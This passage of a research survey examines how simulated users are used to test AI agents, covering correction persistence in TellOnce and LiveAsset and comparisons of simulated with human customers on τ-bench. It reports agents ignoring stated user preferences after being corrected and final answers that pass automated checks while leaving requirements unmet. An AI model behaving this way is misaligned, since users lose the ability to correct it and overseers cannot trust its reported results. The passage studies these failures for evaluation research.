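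### Should a simulator copy what users did?

SWE-WhatIf and the hidden-assessment simulators both use recorded user behaviour as the standard. That is reasonable for how users word their messages and how patient they are, but less convincing for identifying what is wrong with the agent's work, because users overlook mistakes.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said it was hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what agents produce. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without looking closely.

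SWE-WhatIf assumes that users accepted whatever they didn't object to. If a developer missed a security hole, the simulated developer will normally ignore the same hole in a new agent's work. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They also acknowledge that the simulated user reads every command and its output, while a person may only skim them, so the simulated user can catch a breach of a known requirement that the real user would have missed.

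The right standard for simulated users depends on what the test is for. A company that wants to know how an agent will get on with its customers needs simulated users who overlook the same things its customers do. To find out whether an agent accepts correction, researchers need objections known to be justified, plus a few known to be wrong. Recordings can supply the wording and a plausible moment for an objection, but someone has to check independently that the agent made the mistake. The hidden-assessment design could serve both purposes if researchers set the assessment themselves, for example by fixing it at "instruction not followed" after a verified error.

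People who share their sessions may also be unusual. *SWE-chat* includes only developers who installed a new logging tool and published the logs, and about 16% of the sessions come from the tool maker's own project. It has no company code, though 52% of the developers in the survey mentioned working on proprietary or confidential projects. The SWE-WhatIf study did include people with non-technical jobs, but they were only six of the 16 participants, too few to show whether such users object differently.

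The collection misses some of the worst sessions. The logging tool saves a session when the developer commits code, so a developer who gives up and throws the agent's work away leaves no record. Other sessions never start, since 38% in the survey said they work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the job themselves. The recorded users are therefore disproportionately people who found that correcting the agent worked well enough to continue.

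## Whether a simulated user's correction lasts into later tasks

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions for breakdowns, meaning moments when a developer objected to the agent's work. When a session had a breakdown, the next session on the same project also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without any. A difficult project could cause breakdowns in both sessions, so this doesn't prove that agents forget corrections. But the most common kind of breakdown, at 38%, was an agent violating a constraint the developer had stated, and its share was growing.

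In *TellOnce* (2026), Zhou, Guo and colleagues tested whether an agent repeats a behaviour in later tasks after a user has corrected it once. They published the study in June and revised it heavily in October. Their system, also called TellOnce, turns corrections into rules and checks.

### Nineteen tasks from one researcher's sessions

Zhou and colleagues examined 32 long transcripts from about two months of one AI researcher's work with coding agents and found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction. They made 19 test tasks from these cases, with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had removed its temporary files. The task descriptions didn't mention the preference under test. The other 123 cases supplied the rules and memories that some agents could use.

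The table gives the average share of checks passed across six models. Mem0 is an existing memory system that retrieves notes from past conversations.

| What the agent had besides the task | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Notes retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| The rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, each with a scope and a check | 70.1% |

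Agents that could see every rule still failed 45% of the checks. Narrowing the list to the relevant rules didn't help, so the list's length was probably not the main problem. In some failures, the agent repeated the rule in its plan but didn't apply it to the finished work. In others, it treated the preference as less important than completing the task.

One of the researcher's corrections told the agent that it had left debug files again and should clean them up before stopping. Mem0 stored this as a note that the user prefers debug files to be removed by the end. An agent could read the note and still leave the files, much as the web agent in InterruptBench acknowledged a new starting point but left the old one in the form. A software check instead inspects the workspace when the agent tries to finish and sends the agent back to work if it finds debug files.

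The checks added 16 percentage points over the relevant rules alone, or about 28 of the 174 combinations of model and check. Part of that gain may come from extra attempts, as in MUG. In the June version, an agent that failed a check could try again up to three times, while agents given only the rules got no second try. The preferences also all came from one person.

### A user with hidden preferences

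For the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced the researcher with three simulated users. Each has a profile that lists preferences, when they apply, and any exceptions. An invented entry might read, "When you recommend an option, explain the trade-offs, unless I asked for a one-line answer." Neither the agent nor its memory system can read the profile.

GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, plays the user in four steps:

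1. Interpret what has happened in the conversation.
2. Find the preferences that apply.
3. Decide whether to correct the agent.
4. Look again for violations it missed.

If the simulated user finds nothing to correct, it stays silent. Otherwise it writes feedback on what the agent did, with at most one correction per question. The agent can revise its answer, but the simulated user doesn't review the revision, so the experiment can't show whether the agent accepted the correction during the same task.

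The learning stage also helps memory systems by giving them only the sentences that express a lasting preference. Real messages often mix these with instructions for the current task. In a separate test of sorting the two, TellOnce's learner rejected all 48 instructions that applied only to the current task and accepted 113 of the 120 that should last.

The agents worked on two existing benchmarks. In ClawArena, they answer questions and carry out tasks in a workspace whose files change along the way. In the travel tasks from MemoryArena, they make a series of connected plans for a group. Zhou and colleagues used 8 ClawArena scenarios and 30 travel tasks for learning, and 16 scenarios and 60 travel tasks for testing.

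After the last learning task, the researchers froze the agent's memory and gave it new tasks without further corrections. This isolates lasting change, because the agent can no longer improve its score by reacting to a correction. A third test set consists of recorded coding sessions that Wu and colleagues assembled for SWE-Together. It keeps its simulated developer during testing, so only an agent's first submission cleanly measures what it carried over from earlier tasks.

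### From a correction to a rule and a check

TellOnce first determines whether a correction should last and where it applies. It then compares the new rule with the stored ones and adds, revises or replaces a rule. Ordinary code checks simple rules, and a language model checks rules that need interpretation. In later tasks, the agent sees the relevant rules, and a failed check can block an action or send an answer back before the user receives it. The agent can make up to three repairs per question. The user's current instructions override stored rules.

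A check can differ from the correction it is based on. In an example from the June version, the researcher complained about a leftover log file, and the system stored a rule to clean up logs when a piece of work ends. The resulting check blocked any command that wrote to a file with a typical log name. An agent that kept a log while working and deleted it afterwards would have obeyed the researcher but failed the check.

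The October version tests each check before using it. A language model writes examples in which the rule is obeyed, broken, or doesn't apply. A separate call labels the examples without seeing the intended answers, and the check becomes active only if the labels and the check's results all match. If no reliable check is possible, a clear rule remains as advice. In a separate trial with 31 rules, the software couldn't observe enough to judge 19 of them, and 8 of the other 12 received a check that passed all its examples. If that mix is typical, many corrections would end up as plain advice, which agents in the first experiment followed only about half the time.

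### Fewer violations, similar task scores

The violation rate is the percentage of test questions on which the agent broke at least one applicable preference. PGMem, another memory system, was the strongest baseline. The table gives averages over the three simulated users.

| Agent's model and benchmark | Violations, no memory | Violations, PGMem | Violations, TellOnce | Task score, no memory | Task score, PGMem | Task score, TellOnce |
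|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8 | 73.6 | 34.7 | 77.4 | 77.0 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, MemoryArena | 56.5 | 36.5 | 13.6 | 57.5 | 55.6 | 56.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0 | 81.5 | 39.2 | 77.8 | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, MemoryArena | 56.2 | 15.6 | 12.6 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 91.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8 | 88.1 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 67.7 | 72.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MemoryArena | 37.8 | 32.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 | 48.0 | 53.4 |

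TellOnce had the lowest violation rate in every row, and its task scores stayed within two points of the scores without memory. Its violation rate was usually much lower than PGMem's, but for GPT-5.6 Sol on MemoryArena it was only 3 points lower. TellOnce's results there had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across the three users, so the difference may be due to chance.

Without memory, agents broke a preference on almost every ClawArena question. Each profile must therefore contain a preference that applies to nearly every question and that agents don't follow by default. Learning one such preference could produce much of the improvement, and a breakdown by preference would show how much.

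GPT-6 Luna also runs TellOnce's checks and scores the final answers. The scorer isn't told which system produced an answer, but TellOnce has already had up to three attempts to pass the same model's checks. PGMem and Mem0 also use GPT-6 Luna, but only to manage their memories. Scoring by another model or by people would show whether TellOnce's lead depends on having the same model check and score its answers.

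In the June version, which used different splits of the same benchmarks and older agents, Zhou and colleagues tested how well the rules carried over to unfamiliar kinds of task. The violation rate was 2.0% on ClawArena and 97.0% on MemoryArena. They attribute the MemoryArena figure to constraints that none of the learned rules covered.

### A rival team's test

In *LiveAsset*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared TellOnce with their own system, using another simulated user. This user reviews each revision, keeps track of the issues it has already raised, and objects again if the agent's work breaks a requirement that the agent had previously met. It continues until it accepts the work or runs out of turns. The researchers then tested the agents without these corrections, either on the same tasks from the beginning or on related ones.

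The table gives two of the results for agents running on GPT-6 Luna, as percentages. The first column is the share of previously revealed requirements that the agent met on repeated research and reporting tasks. The second is its score on new tasks related to the earlier ones.

| What the agent carried over | Same tasks again | Related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8 | 64.1 |
| Mem0's notes | 60.7 | 89.8 |
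| TellOnce's rules and checks | 73.8 | 74.9 |
| The full record of earlier sessions | 80.1 | 93.3 |
| LiveAsset's requirements and checks | 92.5 | 95.6 |

Giving the agent the full record worked better than TellOnce in both columns, and the main TellOnce experiment didn't include that condition. The full record includes the corrected work as well as the correction, which may give an agent more information than a one-sentence rule. TellOnce did much better than the full record on a set of ordering and booking tasks with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, 92.8% to 76.1%, so the ranking depends on the tasks and the model. Liu and colleagues also had an interest in their own system doing well.

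Their closer look at TellOnce's checks found a problem that is harder to dismiss as a matter of ranking. In 19 of 40 runs with GPT-6 Luna and 16 of 38 with DeepSeek, the final answer passed the checks but left at least one requirement unmet. A different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored these runs. The checks also use a lot of tokens. With GPT-6 Luna, TellOnce used about 372,000 per run, compared with 154,000 for an agent with no memory.

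### Where the correction is stored

TellOnce leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The correction is stored in a library of rules outside the model, and the harness supplies the rules and enforces the checks. Without the library, the agent would presumably go back to its old behaviour. The results therefore describe the whole system, and a low violation rate doesn't mean the model has become more willing to accept correction. The model may make the same mistake on its first attempt in every task and fix it only after a failed check.

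A person can read or delete a stored rule, which is a practical advantage, but the system has to find the right rule each time. In a test with 16 tasks, it selected 93.3% of the relevant rules from a library of 47 and 80.0% from a library of 497. If a user corrects an agent for years, the agent could start to miss old corrections that are still stored.

### The right moment, the wrong lesson

To check whether the simulated users behave like people, Zhou and colleagues used held-out conversations from five AI researchers. They chose 357 moments when a researcher had corrected the agent and 433 comparable moments without a correction. The simulator spoke at 95.3% of the moments with a correction (recall) and stayed silent at 94.0% of those without one. Of its corrections, 86.4% came where the researcher had also corrected the agent (precision). However, it identified the preference behind the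 researcher's correction in only 66.8% of cases.

An agent that followed the simulator's words exactly would learn only about two-thirds of what the researcher meant to teach it. For every 100 real corrections, the simulator sends about 95 messages, of which about 67 convey what the researcher meant. The agent would learn something else from the other 28 or so, and nothing in the five cases where the simulator sends no message. Some of those 28 messages may express another genuine preference, but not the one the researcher had raised.

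False alarms further reduce the share of useful corrections. If 86.4% of the simulator's corrections come at the right time and about 70% of those convey the right preference, about 61 in 100 do both. This is approximate because the published figures are averages over the five researchers. The share could be lower in ordinary use if real corrections are rarer than in the sample, where they made up 45%. If a researcher corrected the agent at 10% of moments, the same error rates would give about 95 well-timed messages and 54 false alarms per 1,000 moments, a precision of 64%.

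The violation rates include at most part of this error, because the scorer compares the agent's work with the simulated user's profile, not with a real person's wishes. If the simulator describes a preference badly, an agent that follows the description may be scored as violating the preference in the profile.

The check also used the profiles of five researchers, which were separate from the three profiles used on the benchmarks. The fidelity figures already appeared in the June version, and OpenAI dates GPT-6 Luna's release to 22 September 2026, so an earlier model almost certainly produced them. The figures support the four-step procedure more than they support the simulator that taught the agents in October.

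Real corrections can also be vaguer than simulated ones. Liu and colleagues examined 331 messages from *SWE-chat* in which developers corrected the agent or clarified a request, and 135 of them pointed out a problem without saying what the developer wanted instead. TellOnce bases its rules on the user's own words and doesn't activate a rule whose meaning is unclear, so it might learn little from such messages. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), which tests agents over several sessions with a simulated user, notes a related limit, which is that real users may reveal preferences through their behaviour without stating them.

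A misunderstood correction may waste a turn within one task, but if the agent stores it as a rule, it can spoil every later task to which the rule seems to apply. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that saved a user's mistaken claims to memory. When the user took the claim back in conversation, one agent's failure rate on later tasks in the same field fell only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Explicitly editing the memory over two turns worked better, cutting the agent's failure rate across all its later tasks from 35.3% to 29.9%.

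TellOnce can replace a rule when later feedback contradicts it. It chose the right kind of update in 15 of 16 test cases, and in 13 it also identified the right existing rule. But someone has to notice the bad rule and object, and the simulated users give no feedback once the memory is frozen.

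## Simulated customers compared with human ones

The check on TellOnce's simulated users relied on conversations from five researchers. Two customer service studies from 2026 made much larger comparisons, with several hundred people each. They replaced the simulated customer with paid participants and kept the agent, the tasks and the scoring the same.

### A customer with a script

Both studies used τ-bench, the most widely used design of this kind, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues released in 2024. The agent works for an online shop or an airline. It must follow a written company policy and has tools to look up and change database records. A language model plays the customer, using a written scenario that the agent can't see. The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

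In one retail scenario, the customer wants to change the desk lamp in an order to the cheapest one available, have any price difference refunded to a gift card, and know how much the refund will be. After the conversation, a program checks whether the database ended up exactly as it should and whether the agent's messages included the required information, such as the refund amount.

The customer's prompt can have up to three parts. The examples here are invented to fit the lamp task.

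| Part of the prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Change the lamp to the cheapest one and have the difference paid to a gift card |
| Limits on knowledge | You know your name and order number, but not which lamps are in stock or what they cost |
| Example dialogue | A short exchange in which a customer admits to not knowing something |

The limits and the example dialogue address two failures that Lu, Holleis and colleagues reported in *ToolSandbox*, a 2024 test of agents that use tools. Simulated users invented facts that weren't in their scenario and sometimes slipped into the assistant's role. Both still occurred in 2026.

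### The same tasks with people in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and attempted every retail task three times with each customer model.

| Model playing the customer | Tasks the agent completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
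| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The same agent scores almost nine points higher when Sonnet 4.5 plays the customer than when Sonnet 3.7 does. The exact gap is uncertain because the scores with each customer had standard deviations of more than three points between runs. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing a customer, or it may have seen τ-bench tasks during training.

The team then recruited roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in each of eight groups and 22 in a ninth. Each person tried four tasks from a set of 18 with the GPT-4o agent. Seshadri and colleagues removed names and hints about personality from the scenarios. They told participants not to make up information, but otherwise to write as they normally would.

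To choose the 18 tasks, the team ran τ-bench five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They took three tasks that the agent never completed, three that it completed once, and so on up to three that it completed every time. The simulated success rate for the whole set was therefore 50%. With the US participants it was 45.2%, which seems close, but the results at two of the six difficulty levels were much further apart:

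| Tasks | With the simulated customer | With US participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level | 0% | 30.8% |
| Moderate level | 60% | 39.0% |
| All 18 tasks | 50.0% | 45.2% |

The simulated customer made the agent look worse than it was on the hardest tasks and better than it was on moderate ones. To keep such errors from cancelling out, Seshadri and colleagues measured the average size of the gap, which they call the expected calibration error:

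$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{i} w_i\,\bigl|s_i^{\text{human}}-s_i^{\text{sim}}\bigr|$$

Here s_i is the agent's success rate at difficulty level i, and w_i is the share of the human conversations at that level. The gaps at the two levels in the table are 30.8 and 21.0 points, and the average gap across all six levels is 15.1 points.

Part of the error at the hardest level probably arose because the team used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵), and the task would then count as one with 0% success. Five new runs would probably have given a higher rate.

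Regression to the mean can't easily explain the error on moderate tasks, where the agent's success rate was 60% with the GPT-4o customer but 39% with people. The agent completed about 68% of all retail tasks with the GPT-4o customer, so its success rate on new runs of the moderate tasks should have risen towards that average. Still, each level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could affect the result.

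Human and simulated conversations were about equally long, but the simulated customer asked questions and used polite expressions about twice as often as people did. Questions appeared in 18.8% of its messages and 9.8% of people's, and polite expressions in 39.2% of its messages and 19.9% of people's.

The reasons for failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones, and decided who was responsible for each failure. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. The customer alone was at fault in 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. Human customers misunderstood instructions, left things ambiguous or did only part of what the scenario asked. A developer who studied only simulated failures would see too little of how the agent handles customers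 who make these mistakes.

### Differences by dialect and age

The US participants described themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The participants in the other three countries were aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Tasks the agent completed | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
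| US, AAVE | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent's success rate was 11.2 percentage points lower for AAVE speakers than for speakers of Standard American English, and the simulated customer predicted AAVE speakers' results less accurately. The gap in success grew from about 8 points among the youngest participants to almost 19 among those aged 55 and over, although the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people. The overall dialect gap remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant.

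The agent often took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging the wrong item. This happened in 39.0% of tasks with AAVE speakers, 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English and 32.2% with the simulated customer. The study can't show that the agent misread the dialect itself, because dialect and race coincide in the sample and the agent never received the same messages in both dialects.

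Prompt changes reduced the simulated customer's calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. When the team told the customer to use fewer polite expressions, the error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent prompt for Kenya increased error by 8.6 points.

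### 451 people and 31 simulated customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States play the customer. The study covered all 165 τ-bench tasks, each with three different participants, and an agent running on GPT-5.2. The same agent then served 31 simulated customers. Zhou and colleagues compared four kinds of behaviour:

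- **Communication style**, such as politeness and the length of messages
- **Information**, meaning how much the customer reveals and how early
- **Clarification**, including questions and expressions of doubt
- **Reaction to errors**, measured by emotional or accusing words and changes of approach

GPT-4o shows some of the differences clearly:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
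|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expression of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

To turn each comparison into a score, the study uses

$$\text{Dice}=100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H},$$

where M is the simulator's value and H is the human one. GPT-4o's politeness scores about 48 and its use of short messages about 7, where 100 would be a perfect match. The formula treats too much and too little alike. A simulator that expresses doubt twice as often as people scores 67, and so does one that expresses it half as often. The score alone therefore can't show whether a simulated customer is too patient or not patient enough.

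The User-Sim Index averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four cover the kinds of behaviour, one measures how closely the agent's success rates with simulated customers match those with people, and one measures agreement with people's ratings of the agent. When Zhou and colleagues compared groups of human participants with each other, the index was 92.7. The best simulated customer, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. A less capable model could be a more realistic customer. For example, GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

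Zhou and colleagues describe the simulated customers as an "easy mode" for the agent. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8%, and lower with four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human. The team attributes the lower rates to those four models' difficulty in following the scenario. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

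An agent could succeed about as often with a simulated customer as with a person even if the conversations were quite different, so matching the human success rate doesn't make a simulated customer realistic. As a simulated customer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 8.1 points, the same as the average error between groups of people, but its overall index was only 60.3.

The language models' feedback was also too generous. People rated the agent after each conversation, and the models rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated how human the agent seemed higher than people did by 55% of the scale, and its overall ratings were higher by 18%. However, it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

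People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passed. A higher success rate on τ-bench is therefore weak evidence that customers got what they wanted.

In one airline task, a human participant and a simulated customer reacted differently to a wrong reservation. The agent opened the wrong reservation, and the participant told it so. When the next one was wrong too, the participant answered "No" and then "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o played the same customer in another conversation, where the agent pointed out that a reservation didn't match the trip. The simulated customer apologised, said it wasn't sure which reservation was right, and told the agent to add three bags to the mismatched one anyway.

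Zhou and colleagues picked this example to illustrate a pattern. They measured reactions to errors less directly, by counting certain words in all of a customer's messages without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. The human figures are also limited because participants were playing a role, and a language model screened out conversations in which they didn't play it well enough. Customers with their own money at stake might be less patient.

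Asking a simulated customer to be more difficult didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the team told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages with emotional language fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. The model's index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Keeping to the script

A simulated customer can follow its instructions perfectly and still be unlike any real person. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, test only whether it follows them. The two standards often give different verdicts:

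| What the customer does | Keeps to the instructions? | Realistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for each question and answers in full, polite sentences | Yes | Often not |
| Gives a phone number before the agent asks | No | Yes |
| Forgets to mention the second item to exchange | No | Yes |
| Claims to see a result that the phone never showed | No | Occasionally |

Human customers would probably do badly on this test, since they caused many of the failures in the four-country study. But a benchmark's designer still needs to know whether the simulated customer followed the script, because if it didn't, the agent may have faced a different task from the intended one.

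Jain and Sandhu used 375 tasks from newer versions of τ-bench, covering retail, airlines, banking and phone support. In phone support, the customer has tools as well and can change settings on a simulated phone. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote between four and eight criteria for each task, based on the customer's instructions, and a second model reviewed them. Opus then graded the conversations. The score is

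$$\text{UFS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j}\mathbb{I}[\text{conversation } i \text{ passes criterion } j],$$

the share of N conversations in which the customer met every criterion that applied. This is a strict standard. A customer that passed each of six independent criteria 97% of the time would score only 83%.

The agent ran on GPT-5.5 throughout. The table gives averages over the four kinds of business.

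| Model playing the customer | Tasks the agent completed | Conversations that kept to the script |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma-31B | 73.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemma-26B | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4% | 59.9% |

The agent's score varied by 15.2 points depending on the customer. The score also doesn't reliably show whether a customer departed from its script. Qwen3.6-35B departed from its script far more often than Gemma-31B, but the agent scored higher with Qwen3.6-35B. The customer committed at least one violation in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

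The most common fault was revealing information too early, with 480 cases. One phone customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." On average, this changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points. But when the agent succeeded with such a customer, it made about one fewer tool call per conversation, so it got full credit for less work. Departing from the goal was rarer, with 134 cases, but lowered the success rate by about 52 points.

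Simulated customers also invented facts. Gemma-26B told the agent that it was turning off airplane mode but never used the tool to do so, so the phone stayed in airplane mode. The language model that grades the conversations can miss such faults. In phone support, a separate automatic check found 54 conversations in which the customer had skipped a required action, and the grader had passed 23 of them on every criterion.

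### One agent, many scores

A success rate in these tests depends on both the agent and the model that plays its user. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested the same agents with nine simulated users. MIMESIS is also the name of their own simulated user, which they trained on human conversations. They trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as its user and another with MIMESIS. A third also trained with MIMESIS and learned from coaching notes based on the simulated user's private thoughts and next message. The table gives the first agent's average score in eight test environments, the points gained by training with MIMESIS instead, and the further points gained by adding coaching.

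| User in the test | Score when trained with GPT-5.5 | Gain from MIMESIS | Further gain from coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditto-8B | 27.59 | +2.17 | +2.32 |
| HumanLM-8B | 26.96 | +3.71 | +1.86 |
| GPT-5.6 | 26.85 | +4.25 | +1.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.53 | +3.20 | +1.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.33 | +4.55 | +0.21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.75 | +1.46 | +2.57 |
| Osim-8B | 25.68 | +3.59 | +0.45 |
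| Sotopia-7B | 24.72 | +4.28 | +2.35 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.51 | +3.70 | +1.71 |

The three agents rank in the same order with every simulated user, so any of these users would identify the best agent. The gaps between agents vary more. Coaching adds 2.57 points when Claude Opus 5 plays the user but only 0.21 when Gemini 3.8 Flash does. Comparing scores from different users can also mislead. The agent trained with MIMESIS outscored the agent trained with GPT-5.5 whenever both were tested with the same user, but its 27.21 with Claude Opus 5 is lower than the other agent's 27.59 with Ditto-8B.

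The differences were much larger when Phan and colleagues ran a GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench. It completed between 82.4% and 84.4% of tasks with three leading models as customers, but only about 48% with two small Qwen3.5 models not specially trained for the role. The paper compares these rates with 63.6% for the same agent with human customers, which is exactly the figure Zhou and colleagues obtained with a GPT-5.2 agent. If the figure comes from their data, part of the apparent gap between human customers and the leading models is due to the newer agent, but the gap of more than 30 points between the leading and small models would remain.

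A low score can therefore be caused by the simulated customer. If a model refused to play the customer at all, every agent would score zero regardless of how well it worked. Anyone comparing agents should read some of the failed conversations before attributing the failures to the agent.

### How an easy customer could flatter an agent

These studies measured whether agents completed tasks, not whether they changed course after a customer objected. Applying the results to correction is therefore an inference, but a plausible one, because the customer's clarity, patience and openness all affect how hard a correction is to follow.

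If simulated customers explain mistakes more fully than people do, a test will overstate how many mistakes an agent fixes. Suppose an agent fixes 90% of its mistakes when the customer says exactly what is wrong and what to do instead, but 50% when the customer says only "Wrong reservation". If a simulated customer gives the full explanation nine times out of ten, the agent fixes 86% of its mistakes. If people do so three times out of ten, it fixes 62%. Patience has a similar effect. An agent that has a 50% chance of fixing a mistake after each objection will fix 94% of them for a customer who objects up to four times, but only half for one who gives up after the first.

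A forthcoming customer can also prevent mistakes. An agent that gets every detail at the start has less to guess, so the test contains fewer corrections and may leave out cases where the agent would have resisted correction.

A customer's cooperation can also cause the agent to fail. If the customer accepts the wrong reservation without objecting, the agent has no chance to correct it and fails a task it might otherwise have completed.

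*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes TIPER, a method for finding simulated users who make an agent's work harder without making the task impossible. TIPER starts with the benchmark's usual simulated user. A language model reads conversations with the agent and rewrites the description of the user's behaviour to expose a weakness. TIPER keeps the new description if the agent does worse and the failures don't come from the user breaking the task. The second condition matters because Xie and colleagues found serious errors by the simulated customer in 28.0% of the 872 conversations they audited from another test with difficult customers.

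The search ran separately for each of seven agents in four areas: phone support, coding, mathematics and deliveries. On new tasks, average success fell in all 28 combinations of agent and area, by a median of 22.9 points. People then checked 150 failed conversations from the tests. They judged the task valid in 148 and found a mistake by the agent in 143.

In one coding task, the agent had to write a function that describes the weather from the temperature and wind speed. It asked the user about units, cut-off values and the wording of the result in a single message. The usual simulated user replied with a list of the exact rules. The user that TIPER had found didn't know the units and said only that it wanted a simple phrase. The agent made up its own cut-offs and finished without asking again. For a temperature of 10 and a wind speed of 3, its function returned "freezing with a light breeze"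 instead of "cold and gentle". The user could have supplied the rules if the agent had asked a narrower question.

Some of the difficult users let wrong assumptions stand. Xie and colleagues compared 139 successful conversations with failed ones on the same tasks and found that uncorrected assumptions often occurred together with an agent trusting a user's report without checking it. This association doesn't show that the user's silence caused the failure, but it suggests that a test in which the user objects to every error will miss the cases where the agent has to notice the problem itself.

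The search selected simulated users for causing failures, so the fall of 22.9 points doesn't estimate how agents would do with ordinary customers. On the User-Sim Index, the selected users were only slightly closer to people than τ-bench's usual customers were, scoring 73.1 instead of 67.5 on airline tasks and 74.3 instead of 72.0 on retail tasks. The effect also depended on which model played the user. With the same written description of a difficult phone support customer, success fell by 25.3 points when GPT-5.4 played the customer, 4.9 points when Claude Sonnet 5 did, and 4.3 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did.

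## Deliberately broken simulators as a test of realism measures

A realism score is useful only if it falls when a simulated user behaves unrealistically. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou and colleagues, from UCLA and the AI-ranking company Arena, damaged a simulator in ten ways and checked whether its scores dropped. One fault, directly relevant to correction, made the simulated user approve broken work. This user scored better than the undamaged one on several existing measures.

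The method comes from research on automatic scores for written text. Sai, Dixit and colleagues created 34 ways to damage a text in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021). One turns "Cameron is the director of Titanic" into a claim about Kate, which should lower any score for factual accuracy. They also asked people how many marks each damaged text should lose, which gave them a human standard for the size of the drop.

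### Two replays of the same session

Zhou and colleagues started from recorded sessions in which people and agents built things such as web apps, games and design files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each recording into a profile of the user's goal, requirements, preferences, manner and conditions for stopping. GPT-5.6 Terra then played that user in a session with a new agent, beginning with the original opening message and files. The simulated user could read text files in the agent's workspace and had instructions to accept work only when the evidence supported the agent's claims.

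For each fault, the researchers replayed a session twice with the same agent, once with the intact simulator and once with the damaged one. For pair i, a measure s gives the difference

$$d_i = s(\text{intact}_i) - s(\text{damaged}_i).$$

A measure counts as detecting the fault if the 95% confidence interval for the average difference lies entirely above zero. For measures that describe a whole group of users, the researchers drew 100 sessions at random, repeated this 200 times, and counted the fault as detected if the intact group scored higher in at least about 97.5% of the draws.

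Pairing removes differences between tasks but not random variation. Each replay uses a fresh copy of the agent, so the two conversations can diverge for reasons unrelated to the fault. The intact simulator also wrote more messages than real users did, which affects several of the results.

### Ten faults, three earlier suites

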